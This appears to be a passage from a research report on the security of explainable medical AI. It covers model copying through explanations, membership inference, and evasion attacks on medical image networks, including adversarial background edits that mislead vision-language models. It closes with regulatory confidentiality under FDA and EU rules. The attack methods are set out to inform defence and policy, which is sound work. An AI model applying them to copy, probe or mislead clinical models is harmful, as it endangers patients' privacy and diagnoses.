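Networks that read medical scans are usually closer in size to ResNet-18 than to the digit network. Oksuz and colleagues describe a later attack that copied a ResNet without any real images. The copy reached 81 percent accuracy after 2.5 million answers with explanations, compared with 20 million without them. Submitting 2.5 million scans at one a second would take about a month, and a hospital should notice that.

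The gain can also be modest when researchers change only the explanation. In one such comparison from the review, adding attributions raised the copy's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and 9.25 points on colour photographs.

These image results all come from non-medical pictures. The review's clearest medical example is a logistic regression trained on breast-cancer data. An attacker copied it closely with 100 queries, using LIME or SHAP to choose which inputs to try next. The same attack failed on images because attributions for single pixels were not informative enough.

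### Counterfactuals and the alarm threshold

A counterfactual can reveal a model's decision rule even if the product never shows a probability. Suppose the ward screen shows only whether the alarm is on and the nearest patient for whom it would be off. For the example patient, with values (1, 2, 1), that nearest point is about (0.64, 1.12, 0.42). The differences are 0.36, 0.88 and 0.58, which are in the ratio 5 : 12 : 8.

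The weights are in the same ratio, because the shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle. The attacker now knows that the alarm goes off when 5 · age + 12 · lactate + 8 · heart rate exceeds 20, but not how steeply the probability rises beyond that point. If the maker rules out changes to age, as counterfactual methods often do, the attacker needs a second counterfactual from a patient of a different age.

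The boundary of a neural network is curved, so each counterfactual reveals only a small part of it and the attacker has to collect many. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) analyses this process using the geometry of many-sided solids. A copy trained on counterfactuals tends to put the boundary in slightly the wrong place, a problem for the attacker that the paper also addresses.

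In one experiment that Oksuz and colleagues review, an attacker copied a model that predicted income from census data. After 1,000 queries, the copy agreed with the original about 93 percent of the time, although the attacker knew only the distribution of each input, not how the inputs were related. Another attack used counterfactuals to recover decision trees and random forests exactly. A maker that sells a proprietary random forest could lose its whole product this way, but one that already publishes its decision tree loses nothing.

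### Why membership can disclose a diagnosis

Unlike copying a model, which mainly harms its maker, membership inference harms patients. If everyone in the training data had the same disease, as in the earlier HIV clinic example, knowing that a patient's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) also describes this risk. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, 2024) points out the same problem with models that choose between treatments for one disease.

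A patient's presence in the training data reveals much less if the data covered every admission to a large hospital. The attacker must also already have information about the person to test whether it was in the training data. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) notes that such attacks would be far more worrying if they worked with much less of a patient's record.

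*Explanations Leak* (2026) argues that this kind of leakage makes the model itself more likely to count as personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

### Why attributions differ on training records

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) found that gradient attributions can be smaller and more even for training records than for new ones. Training adjusts the model until it classifies its training records confidently, which tends to move the boundary between classes away from them. Small changes to an input far from the boundary hardly affect the model's output, so the gradient is small.

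The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a patient exactly on the alarm threshold, 0.131 for the example patient and only 0.018 for a patient with z = 4. If a model assigns probabilities unusually close to 0 or 1 to its training records, their gradients will be unusually small. An attacker can then calculate the variance of a record's attribution across the inputs and guess "member" if it is below a cut-off.

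A score with three weights can't be adjusted much to fit any single patient, so it is almost as accurate on new patients as on training patients. A large network trained on few records can fit each one separately. This is overfitting, and it makes the model more accurate on training records than on new ones.

Shokri and colleagues tested models trained on two sets of hospital data, with opposite results:

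| | Texas hospital stays | Diabetic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict which of 100 procedures a patient had | Predict readmission within 30 days |
| Inputs per patient | 6,170 | 127 |
| Accuracy on training records | 98% | 64% |
| Accuracy on new records | 52% | 61% |
| Membership attack using gradients | Worked | No better than guessing |

The Texas model had memorised much of its training data, while the diabetes model had barely overfitted. The number of inputs also mattered. In experiments with artificial data, gradients had almost no link to membership with fewer than about 100 inputs, and a clear link with 1,000 to 10,000.

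The gradient attack also failed on ordinary photographs, where gradients vary too much from one image to the next. Attacks using the variance of LIME or SmoothGrad explanations did no better than guessing on any dataset. Shokri and colleagues suspect this is because LIME and SmoothGrad test the model on unrealistic inputs, in which case the privacy would be a side effect of a weakness in the methods.

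The explanation often added little to what an attacker could learn in other ways. An attack given several kinds of information did only as well as one given the single most useful kind. The researchers found no sign that the explanation revealed anything more to an attacker who could already measure the model's error on each record. A product that shows detailed probabilities may therefore leak much of the same information without any explanation.

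### Explanations that cite past cases

Some explanations show the user the past patient records that most influenced the answer. These leak most directly because they display training records. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) give the same warning about example-based explanations in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, their review of 57 studies.

Shokri and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression on 2,000 of the diabetic patients. They submitted each training patient's record and checked whether that record was among the cases cited to explain the model's prediction. A patient's own record is often influential because the model learned from it.

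| Patients in the training data | Revealed when the product cites 1 case | 5 cases | 10 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Aged under 10 (0.2% of the data) | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Asian American (0.6%) | 33% | 70% | 95% |

This data came from the same source as the diabetes data on which the gradient attack had failed, so avoiding overfitting does not protect records that the explanation itself displays. The attack also produces no false alarms, because the attacker sees the record.

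Unusual patients tend to have more influence on a model, which probably explains the higher figures for young children. Not every minority was at greater risk, though, and the figures for small groups are rough, since 0.2 percent of 2,000 is only four patients. As the training set grew, the share of patients revealed fell slowly, although the number rose.

Reviewers of the clinical trials favour example-based explanations because clinicians can check them against the patient. A product could show these explanations safely only if the example cases were artificial or came from patients who had agreed to have them shown.

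### The attacks of 2026

*XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) presents a membership attack that needs only one explained answer per person. The attack estimates how far the person's record is from the model's decision boundary. In the deterioration score, the example patient is 1.11 standard deviations from the nearest counterfactual. For a neural network, the attacker measures the distance to the counterfactual the product returns, or calculates it from the straight-line approximation that LIME fits around the record.

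The attacker then needs a cut-off to separate members from non-members. Hamdache and colleagues set it using records whose membership they already knew, because members were usually further from the boundary than non-members but sometimes closer. Their main results on tabular data used 300 members and 300 non-members, although 20 to 30 of each were usually enough.

They compared this with a "gap attack", which needs no explanation and guesses "member" whenever the model gets a record right. When half of the records are members, the gap attack's accuracy is

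½ + ½ · (accuracy on training records − accuracy on new records)

The table shows how often each attack guessed correctly, where 50 percent is chance. NICE, Wachter and Growing Spheres are programs that search for counterfactuals in different ways.

| Data | Gap attack, no explanation | LIME | NICE | Wachter | Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital stays | 65.2% | 64.0% | 62.7% | 76.3% | 82.0% |
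| Shopping records | 69.2% | 85.0% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 95.0% |
| Location records | 66.1% | 71.0% | 74.0% | 79.5% | 80.2% |

The highest figure, 95 percent, is for shopping records. On the hospital data, two of the four explanations were slightly less useful to the attacker than checking whether the model was right, which is called the gap attack. Growing Spheres beat the gap attack by about 17 points. It searches outwards from the record until the model's answer changes, so its result may track the true distance to that point more closely than the result from NICE, which starts from another real record.

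A missing explanation can suggest that a patient's record was in the training data. On the hospital data, Growing Spheres found a counterfactual for 96 percent of records outside the training data but only 78 percent of those in it, probably because the training records were too far from the decision boundary.

All the models in the table were overfitted. The gap attack on the hospital model was right 65.2 percent of the time, which implies that the model was about 30 points more accurate on its training records than on new ones. On census data, where the model generalised well, the counterfactual attacks were right 49 to 51 percent of the time. When the researchers trained a model that generalised better on the shopping data, LIME distances for members and non-members overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them.

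An attacker can also estimate the distance to the boundary without explanations. Hamdache and colleagues list an earlier attack that reached 80.3 percent on the Texas data by submitting about 10,000 altered versions of each record and looking only at the model's answers. Growing Spheres gave a similar result from one query, although the two attacks targeted different models, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

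Other medical results are mixed. Oksuz and colleagues report that in *Explanations Leak*, adding counterfactuals to a membership attack on EEG data (recordings of brain activity) raised the attack's accuracy from 58 to 77 percent. In another study they review, an attack based on counterfactual distance performed close to guessing in several tests on diabetes data, and its best result, on credit data, was modest.

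Some of the strongest results are for non-medical images. One attack on an image model for small colour photographs had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93 with various explanations. A version without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so part of the improvement came from the new method. Attacks also keep improving. Oksuz and colleagues report that *DeepLeak* (2026) found up to 74.9 percent more leakage than earlier explanation-based attacks.

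### What the success rates mean for one patient

Most of these experiments use test sets in which half of the people are members. Members would be a much smaller share of the customers an insurer might check. Suppose an insurer tests 1,000 people, 10 of whom were in the training data, with an attack that is right 82 percent of the time for members and non-members alike. It would flag about 8 members and 178 non-members, so fewer than one in twenty of the people flagged would be members.

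*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* questions whether membership inference attacks are a realistic threat. It argues that an inference violates privacy only if it is unequivocal, and that these attacks rarely produce unequivocal inferences. But a wrong guess can also hurt someone if an insurer acts on it.

A cautious attacker could flag only the clearest cases. Huang and colleagues designed an attack for this purpose and tested it on image models they had adapted from larger pretrained ones. On one set of photographs, it identified 2.5 percent of members while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of non-members. Shokri and colleagues' simpler cut-off attack found only 0.12 percent of members at the same error rate.

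If half of the people tested were members, about 96 percent of the new attack's flags would be correct, but that would fall to about 20 percent if only one in a hundred were members. The attacker would also have to train many imitation models, some with the person's record and some without it.

Oksuz and colleagues note that unusual records repeatedly leak more than typical ones, so a model could pass a test of average leakage and still expose someone with a rare disease. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) adds that a widely used test for membership leakage can substantially underestimate it.

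The most vulnerable models are also the least likely to reach patients. A model that is right 98 percent of the time on its training records but only 52 percent on new ones would do badly in any proper validation. In medicine, the risk is probably greatest for models trained on small datasets with many inputs, such as genetic data or records of a rare disease, where overfitting is hard to avoid.

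### Reading a patient's values from an explanation

An explanation can also reveal information about the patient it describes, even if that patient was never in the training data. Suppose someone obtains a printout showing that lactate contributed 2.4 to a patient's deterioration score. If they know that the model's weight for lactate is 1.2, they can divide to learn that the patient's lactate was 2 without seeing the laboratory result.

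Researchers have done this with more complicated models. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, the attacker submitted their own inputs to learn how inputs relate to SHAP values, then used another person's SHAP report to estimate that person's inputs. The researchers demonstrated the attack on machine-learning services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. In another study, researchers inferred sex or race from attributions even when the model did not use either, because other inputs were correlated with them. Saliency maps can also help someone reconstruct the original image.

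Training with differential privacy doesn't stop an explanation from revealing information about the patient being assessed, since it protects only the records in the training data. Inside a hospital the risk is small, because staff who see the explanation can usually see the patient's record too. The risk is greater if the explanation ends up somewhere the record doesn't, such as an insurance claim or the manufacturer's error logs.

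### Whether a hospital product gives the necessary access

Many of these attacks assume an online service that accepts any input and returns an exact explanation. *TIER* (2026), for example, describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool that returns an attribution map for an X-ray, and an attacker who alters the X-ray slightly and watches how the map changes. Some medical products work like this, but many don't.

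| Attack | What the attacker needs | Where a hospital product might allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying from gradients or counterfactuals | Freely chosen inputs, precise explanations and, for large networks, very many queries | A risk calculator with typed inputs, or a cloud service open to other software |
| Membership from attributions | The person's full record, a way to submit it, and similar data for setting the cut-off | The same products, for someone who already has the record |
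| XposedMIA | The person's full record, one explained answer, and some records of known membership | Mainly a hospital or company that supplied training data |
| Membership from cited cases | The person's record, or a similar one | Any product that displays real training records |
| Reading values from a report | Another patient's explanation, and knowledge of how the product produces explanations | Any product whose explanations leave the hospital |

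A typical radiology tool takes scans straight from the hospital's imaging system and displays a coloured overlay. A radiologist can't easily submit thousands of invented images to it, and the overlay is much less precise than a list of gradients. A risk score with typed inputs is far more exposed, although this kind of model is also the easiest to copy from its outputs alone, without explanations.

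The people with the best access often have the least to gain from membership inference, because a nurse who can submit a patient's complete record can usually read the diagnosis in it. The more plausible attacker is an outsider, such as an insurer, who has records from another source and can use the product through an online service.

Withholding explanations would not stop every attack. Oksuz and colleagues point out that attackers can build their own explanations from the model's answers alone, though this takes more queries. They also warn about global explanations, which regulators find useful. If a maker publishes a simple model that imitates its opaque one, the imitation can leak more about the training records than the original does, and the maker can't undo the release.

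None of the attacks described here targeted a medical device in clinical use. The Google, Microsoft and IBM services show that commercial explanation software can leak, but none of these studies measured how much a hospital's own product reveals. A maker could find out before release by running the attacks on its own model with and without the explanations.

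## Whether knowing a model makes it easier to mislead

In an evasion attack, an attacker slightly alters a scan or record so that the model gives a wrong answer about that patient. Someone who has the weights of an ordinary image network can make it give wrong answers for almost every image. Keeping the weights secret makes the attack harder, but how much harder depends on what else the attacker knows. Much medical AI also starts from parts that anyone can download.

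### How a small change flips an answer

To silence the alarm for the example patient, whose deterioration score has z = 1.7, someone would have to lower z to 0. Lowering all three inputs by the same amount d lowers z by (0.5 + 1.2 + 0.8) · d, so d has to be 0.68 standard deviations. This would require false entries in the patient's record, such as a lactate of 1.32 instead of 2.

Images are easier to alter unnoticed because they have so many inputs. For example, a linear score might read 50,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker could change every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the picture would look much the same. If each change goes in the direction that raises the score, the effects add up to 50,000 · 0.01 · 0.01 = 5, enough to raise a probability from about 0.08 to 0.92. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, typically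 leaving a total of about 0.02.

A deep network is not linear, but it behaves almost linearly for very small changes to its input, so its gradient can be used in place of a linear model's weights. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) showed how much the direction of those changes matters. Faint noise designed to mislead a network that detects diabetic eye disease cut its AUC from 0.86 to 0.44. With the same noise shuffled among the pixels, the AUC was 0.85.

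### The first demonstrations and the motives

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Chung and colleagues trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma, and then attacked those networks. Their white-box attacks used the target network's own weights, while their black-box attacks used a substitute, a separately trained network with the same architecture. An altered image that fools the substitute often fools the target too, which researchers call transfer.

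| Images shown to the network | Accuracy on retinal photographs | Accuracy on chest X-rays | Accuracy on skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint noise, made with the target's weights | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint noise, made on a substitute | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Visible patch, made with the target's weights | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Visible patch, made on a substitute | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

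Secret weights protected the skin network to some extent and the eye network hardly at all.

*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) describes who might want to mislead a medical model. Most of its examples concern money. American insurers use machine learning to process claims, and doctors already choose billing codes with the insurer's reaction in mind. For instance, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination. It suggested billing for the diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is true, but the doctor has chosen the input to get a particular output.

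Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues imagine that an insurer might one day refuse to pay for removing a mole unless a network classifies it as malignant, which would give a dishonest dermatologist a reason to alter the photograph. A company running a drug trial could alter the scans taken after treatment. A well-meaning doctor could word a record so that an algorithm approves opioids for a patient in severe pain.

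Finlayson (2019) wrote in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* that evasion was far from the biggest concern about machine learning in medicine, and he ranked both biased data and models that fail on new populations well above it. He called the imaging scenarios hypothetical because he could find no insurer or regulator using image networks for approvals. He also thought attacks meant to injure patients were unlikely, because methods for hacking pacemakers had existed for over a decade and few people seemed motivated to use them.

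### What partial knowledge is worth

The substitutes in the 2018 experiments were unusually good stand-ins for the target. Bortsova and colleagues point out that earlier medical studies had trained the substitute and the target on the same data, which an outsider cannot do if the maker's data are private. They therefore varied what the two networks shared. The table gives the target's AUC under attack, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. All the networks in it began training from random weights.

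| What the substitute shared with the target | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Architecture and training data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Architecture only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Training data only | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Neither | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Neither, and half as much data | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

On the lymph-node slides, the attack lost more than half its effect when the attacker lacked either the target model's architecture or its training data. On the retinal photographs, an attacker who lacked both and had a smaller dataset barely reduced the target model's performance. Real outsiders may do even worse, because even the substitute models trained on "different" data used images of other patients from the same public collection.

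Most developers, however, start with a base model rather than random weights. A base model is a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset and published, which developers then adapt to their own task. For medical images, they have usually chosen a network trained on ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs.

When Bortsova and colleagues started both networks from an ImageNet base, the attack cut the AUC on retinal photographs from 0.94 to 0.00 with the same architecture, so the target ranked almost every diseased eye below every healthy one. With a different architecture, the AUC fell to 0.24. On chest X-rays, it fell from 0.78 to 0.31 with the same architecture and to 0.50 with a different one. On lymph-node slides, the attack was weaker with the shared base than without it, and the base had not made the target network more accurate. The researchers suspect that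 networks that benefit more from their base also keep more of it, so they make similar mistakes.

If the target came from the ImageNet base and the substitute did not, the AUC on retinal photographs was 0.80, even when the two shared an architecture. Knowing which base model a product was built from therefore helps an attacker a great deal, but a maker can hardly keep this secret. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2018 that nearly all the most successful published medical networks adapted one of a small set of ImageNet models, so an attacker could try them all.

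### Full access, partial knowledge and queries compared

Neither of these medical experiments let the attacker query the target, so they don't show how all three kinds of access compare. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) compared all three in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, but on everyday images. They adapted 21 public base models into 352 classifiers and tested about 20,000 pairings of substitute and target.

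An attack that used only the public base model was nearly as effective as one with full access, and clearly more effective than one that relied on queries. On average, having the base model's weights was at least as useful as knowing the product's training method and data without having any weights.

The comparison with queries is limited because the attacker got only 10 queries per image, and such attacks usually take 1,000 to 100,000, according to the paper. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to 50,000 for forcing a particular wrong label when the service returns only labels. Starting from an image made using a public substitute model cut one method's average from 10,522 queries to 2,350, and half of the images needed 12 or fewer. Methods that use queries alone have also improved, and *ADBA* (2024) reports an average below 800.

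These figures again come from everyday images, and whether 800 queries is a lot depends on the product. An online service might answer them in minutes, but outsiders can't query a typical radiology tool, so an attacker can rely only on transfer. The closest evidence from a real product is Zhang and colleagues' attack on a commercial chest X-ray prototype, described earlier, which worked without access to the prototype's internals.

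Transfer is also unreliable for any single image. Arakelyan and colleagues cite research which found it nearly impossible to predict whether a particular altered image would fool an unseen model. This matters to someone committing fraud, because a failed attempt might start an investigation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024) found that some of the attacks on 3D scans that worked best on the substitute transferred poorly, apparently because they fitted the substitute too closely. However, attacks that altered the scan's spatial frequencies (its coarse and fine texture) transferred well.

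Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives its maker some protection, but the maker cannot assume that an outsider will fail to mislead the model. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the system has to withstand an attacker who knows most of how it works.

### Products built on a published base

Some base models are now trained on medical images. One of them, UNI2-h, turns microscope images of tissue into features for other software to classify. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used UNI2-h to make one faint noise pattern, then added the same pattern to images it had not been designed for.

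| Base model | Accuracy before | Accuracy with the pattern | Did the researchers use its weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | not given here | 12% | Yes |
| Virchow2 | 97% | 26% | No |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96% | 49% | No |

The task had nine tissue types, so 12 percent is about what guessing would achieve. On a separate set of cancer images, the drop was smaller, about 20 percent across the models.

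The pattern worked by scrambling the base model's features before they reached the final classifier. A maker that adds a small classifier to such a base model and keeps only the classifier secret is therefore hiding the part the attacker doesn't need. One pattern could also affect many companies' products at once.

Makers can retrain the whole network instead of just adding a classifier. Arakelyan and colleagues found that this greatly weakened attacks developed on other models adapted from the same base, but attacks developed on the base itself remained highly effective. Private training data did help protect models in Bortsova and colleagues' experiments, and an outsider cannot guess that data the way they can guess the choice of base.

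Keeping a model's weights closed does not guarantee protection either. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) used four public models to alter only the background of medical images, then showed the images to six language models that can read pictures. On a scale where 1 is complete success, the attack scored 0.79 against the open model InternVL and just under 0.5 against Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lowest score in their main comparisons, about 0.39, was for MedVLM-R1, a specialised medical model. Another language model judged whether each wrong diagnosis counted as a success, so the scores are rough, and Google has since released newer models. Because the attack left the diseased area unchanged, a radiologist should still have been able to read the scan correctly.

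Bortsova and colleagues advise makers not to publish a product's architecture, its starting weights or the names of the public datasets it used if users have a motive to manipulate the product and could do so undetected. They do not want makers to hide how they evaluated the product, because outsiders need that to judge whether it is safe. Their advice to withhold details partly conflicts with the FDA's draft, in which the agency asks for the class of model and the source of the data in the public summary.

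They also suggest that makers avoid standard architectures and public base models where they can, but concede that this might reduce performance. In their tests, the retinal network had an AUC of 0.94 with the ImageNet base and 0.86 without it. A maker that gave up the base for security would make a rare attack harder, but its model would give more wrong answers for ordinary patients.

### What an explanation adds

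A feature attribution shows an attacker which inputs are worth changing. In *A View on Vulnerabilites*, Pachl, Langer and colleagues survey more than 70 publications up to March 2024. They report that attackers have used explanations to change only the pixels or features that matter most. This shortens the search for an effective change and keeps the success rate high while altering fewer pixels. Some of these attacks work without access to the model's internals.

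Explanations add little for an attacker who already has the model's weights or a good substitute model, since the attacker can compute the gradient directly from the weights or compute attributions on the substitute. They are most useful to an attacker who can make only a few queries and has no substitute.

Explanations most clearly make a model easier to mislead when it is a risk calculator with typed inputs. Someone who wanted the alarm off could read the value to type from the example patient's counterfactual, a lactate just under 0.58. They could also find the threshold by trying a few values, so hiding the counterfactual would only delay them. The effective protection is to use a laboratory result that the user can't edit. With a chest X-ray, a coloured overlay might show that the network relied on the upper left lung. An attacker would then know which region to concentrate on, but would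 learn much less than from a gradient for every pixel.

Explanations might also help detect an attack, since an altered image can produce an odd-looking attribution. Bortsova and colleagues regard this as partial protection at best, because an attacker who expects the check can design an attack to evade it.

A more readable design is not necessarily easier to fool. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023) reviews an experiment by Shah and colleagues on software that detects diabetic eye disease. Images altered to fool one ordinary network reduced another network's accuracy by 45 percent, but reduced accuracy by only 0.6 percent in a system that first looks for individual lesions. However, the lesion-based system may have done well mainly because it was so different from the network the images were designed to fool. An attack designed for it might have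 worked better.

Much of this evidence comes from outside medicine. In *Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems*, Imam (2024) found little research on the security of explanations in health care. Pachl and colleagues list intensive-care monitor signals among the kinds of data that researchers have hardly tested.

### Adversarial training and its cost

The main technical defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter training images to fool the network and then train it to classify them correctly. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that general-purpose defences of this kind materially reduced accuracy. Bortsova and colleagues add that adversarial training has worked less well against attacks developed on another model and then transferred than against attacks developed on the target model itself.

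Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an ordinary network is right on 95 percent of normal scans and none of the altered ones, while a hardened network is right on 92 percent and 60 percent. (These numbers are invented.) If a share q of scans has been altered, the hardened network gives more correct answers overall only when

0.60 · q > 0.03 · (1 − q)

which means that q must exceed about 4.8 percent. If one scan in 10,000 has been altered, the hardened network gets about 300 more normal scans wrong in order to rescue, on average, less than one altered scan. The calculation would look different for an insurer's fraud check, where dishonest users might submit a large share of the images.

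Developers can instead blur, compress or filter each image before it reaches the network. This is easy to add, but *BAPLe++* (2026) notes that the effect of these changes on the accuracy of medical base models is still poorly understood.

A hospital can also protect the image instead of the model. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggest that imaging equipment compute a digital fingerprint of each scan at capture, so the hospital can later check whether anyone has changed the file. This doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, and it works no matter how much the attacker knows about the network. It wouldn't stop someone from sticking a misleading patch on a camera lens, because the fingerprint would match the altered picture. It also wouldn't catch a dermatologist who takes ten photographs and submits the one that best serves their purpose.

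### The record in health care

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found sophisticated evasion attacks in health care, although cruder manipulation of billing systems was extremely common. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019), where some of them worked, also said that the sophisticated attacks had not made a significant impact outside research.

Those statements do not establish what has happened since 2019. An evasion attack would also be hard to recognise afterwards, because the altered scan looks normal and the wrong answer looks like an ordinary network error. Finlayson and colleagues add that an attacker could pick borderline cases, on which specialists already disagree. Unless a hospital keeps digital fingerprints of its original images, an investigator may have nothing to compare the file with.

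Access to medical images has been easier to document. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images, with patient details, on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Anyone could open them without hacking tools. The exposed images could supply the data for a substitute model, though reading an image is not the same as changing it before a model analyses it. The researchers list blackmail, ransomware and deliberate changes to data among the risks of such breaches. A criminal can extort a hospital by locking its files or threatening to publish them, without knowing anything about its AI.

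The autumn 2026 rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks makes break-ins more likely, and an intruder who can alter files in an imaging archive has overcome the main obstacle to evasion. AI tools could also help people with less expertise train a substitute model. The rise is not by itself evidence that attackers have begun to target clinical predictions.

Most intruders would have simpler ways to do harm. Someone who can change a scan can often swap it for another patient's, delete it or edit the written report. Adding subtle noise makes sense only if the attacker needs a wrong answer to go unnoticed when a person checks the image, as in insurance fraud or a falsified clinical trial.

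A break-in could also remove the protection of keeping weights secret. A thief who copied the weights from one hospital's computer would have the white-box access used to reduce accuracy to zero in the 2018 experiments.

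## Ways to explain without exposing the model

A maker can meet much of both demands by deciding, item by item, who receives what. The table covers six things it might disclose.

| Item | Who needs it | What it gives an attacker | How to limit access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance by patient group | Hospitals, clinicians, patients, regulators | Very little, beyond which groups the model serves badly | No limit needed |
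| Description of the training data | Hospitals, regulators, outside researchers | Dataset names help in building a substitute model | Publish the patient mix, hospitals and equipment, and consider giving dataset names only to the regulator |
| Type of model | Hospitals, regulators | A narrower list of designs to try | Little reason to limit it |
| Explanation of a single result | The treating clinician, sometimes the patient | Slopes, thresholds and clues to membership | Signed-in users, real patients, a coarse display |
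| Architecture, including any base model | Regulators, security testers | A much better substitute model | Confidential filing, or a contract |
| Weights | The developer, and occasionally an assessor | The whole model | Keep them on the maker's server, or encrypt them on the device |

The hardest decision is how much to disclose about the training data. Outside researchers exposed the COVID-19 shortcut because they could see where the X-rays came from, but naming a public dataset also helps an attacker train a substitute model. A maker could withhold the names and instead describe the hospitals, scanners and patients, which would let a buyer judge whether the model suits its own wards. Outsiders could not examine the images, though, so the maker would lose some free scrutiny.

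A maker can tailor the model's documentation to each reader and protect it with legal arrangements. Explanations of individual results reach every user, so they also need technical limits.

### Confidential filing with a regulator

The FDA already has a procedure, described in its *Device Master Files*, for a company that will show its secrets to the regulator but not to its customers. A supplier, such as a firm that sterilises implants, sends the agency a file on its process. The supplier then gives each device maker it works for a signed letter of authorisation to include in the maker's application. The letter lets FDA reviewers consult the file without the device maker seeing it. After the agency approves the application, the supplier can't withdraw its permission.

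Freedom-of-information law still applies to these files. The FDA withholds trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and it tells suppliers to mark the passages they think qualify. As with the public summary, the test concerns commercial value rather than security. For devices that go through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, federal regulations in the eCFR make test protocols public after the agency's decision unless someone shows that they fall into either category. If a maker files a plan for attacking its own model, that plan could therefore become public.

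### The proposed master file for foundation models

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether the same system could cover foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies adapt for their products. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to the agency's files on drug ingredients when she spoke to MedTech Dive. The maker of a gel capsule may not want to share its recipe with the drug company, but the FDA needs the recipe to assess the drug.

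The file might also include the uses the developer supports, results on healthcare benchmarks, results by patient group, safety guardrails and the availability of audit logs, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Covington says developers could submit much of this as a model card. Neither account mentions the weights.

One file could serve every device built on the same model, which would avoid repeated paperwork and help reviewers treat those devices consistently. But the file would not authorise the model for any medical use. As Hall Render explains, each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

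Under this proposal, the device maker would have to defend a product whose main component it cannot inspect, and its regulator might know of failures that the maker does not. The hospital would have even less access to this information. The proposal is a good way to let the FDA check the model while keeping its details secret, but it doesn't give clinicians an explanation they can read.

Updates are another difficulty because a language model running on its developer's servers may change several times a year, much more often than a material such as an alloy. The FDA already says suppliers need to notify their clients before changing a product or process, so a device maker would be wise to sign a contract that requires notice of model updates.

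The file would also be voluntary, and medical devices are probably a small part of a large AI company's business. Innolitics thinks developers might compete by publishing in their model cards the information device makers need for FDA review. That would help only where the device maker can choose between models of similar quality.

### Confidentiality under the AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects the information makers give to officials. It has applied since August 2025, three years before the high-risk rules reach medical devices. Authorities and assessment bodies must keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need to assess a system's risk, and they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it.

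Secure storage and deletion matter because a regulator holding detailed files on hundreds of medical models is itself an attractive target for attackers. Both duties also cover information with no commercial value.

Article 78 doesn't cover hospitals, so a maker that lets a hospital's security team study the model's architecture has to rely on a contract to keep the details private.

For general-purpose models, the AI Act goes further than the FDA's proposal. Article 53 requires developers to give companies that build on their models documentation of details such as the architecture, the number of parameters, and the type and origin of the training data. Developers can still protect trade secrets, but a European device maker should receive directly some of the information that an American one would have to leave for the FDA to review.

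### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the individual's right to reasons

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the 2025 case about a refused phone contract, the EU Court of Justice left a regulator or court to weigh the company's trade secrets against the person's right to an explanation. It also barred national laws under which trade secrets always override that right.

The Court suggested that a company might explain a result by telling the person how far different personal data would have changed it. It rejected both a bare formula and a detailed account of every step in the calculation. The suggested approach is useful for medicine too. It is close to a counterfactual explanation, which doesn't require disclosing the model's weights.

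Counterfactuals are among the most useful explanations to an attacker, but mainly when the attacker can collect many of them. Someone using the right to an explanation gets an answer about one decision, based on their own data. They could not copy a large network from a single counterfactual, and they don't need an attack to learn about their own illness. The right therefore limits the number of queries without any software to enforce the limit.

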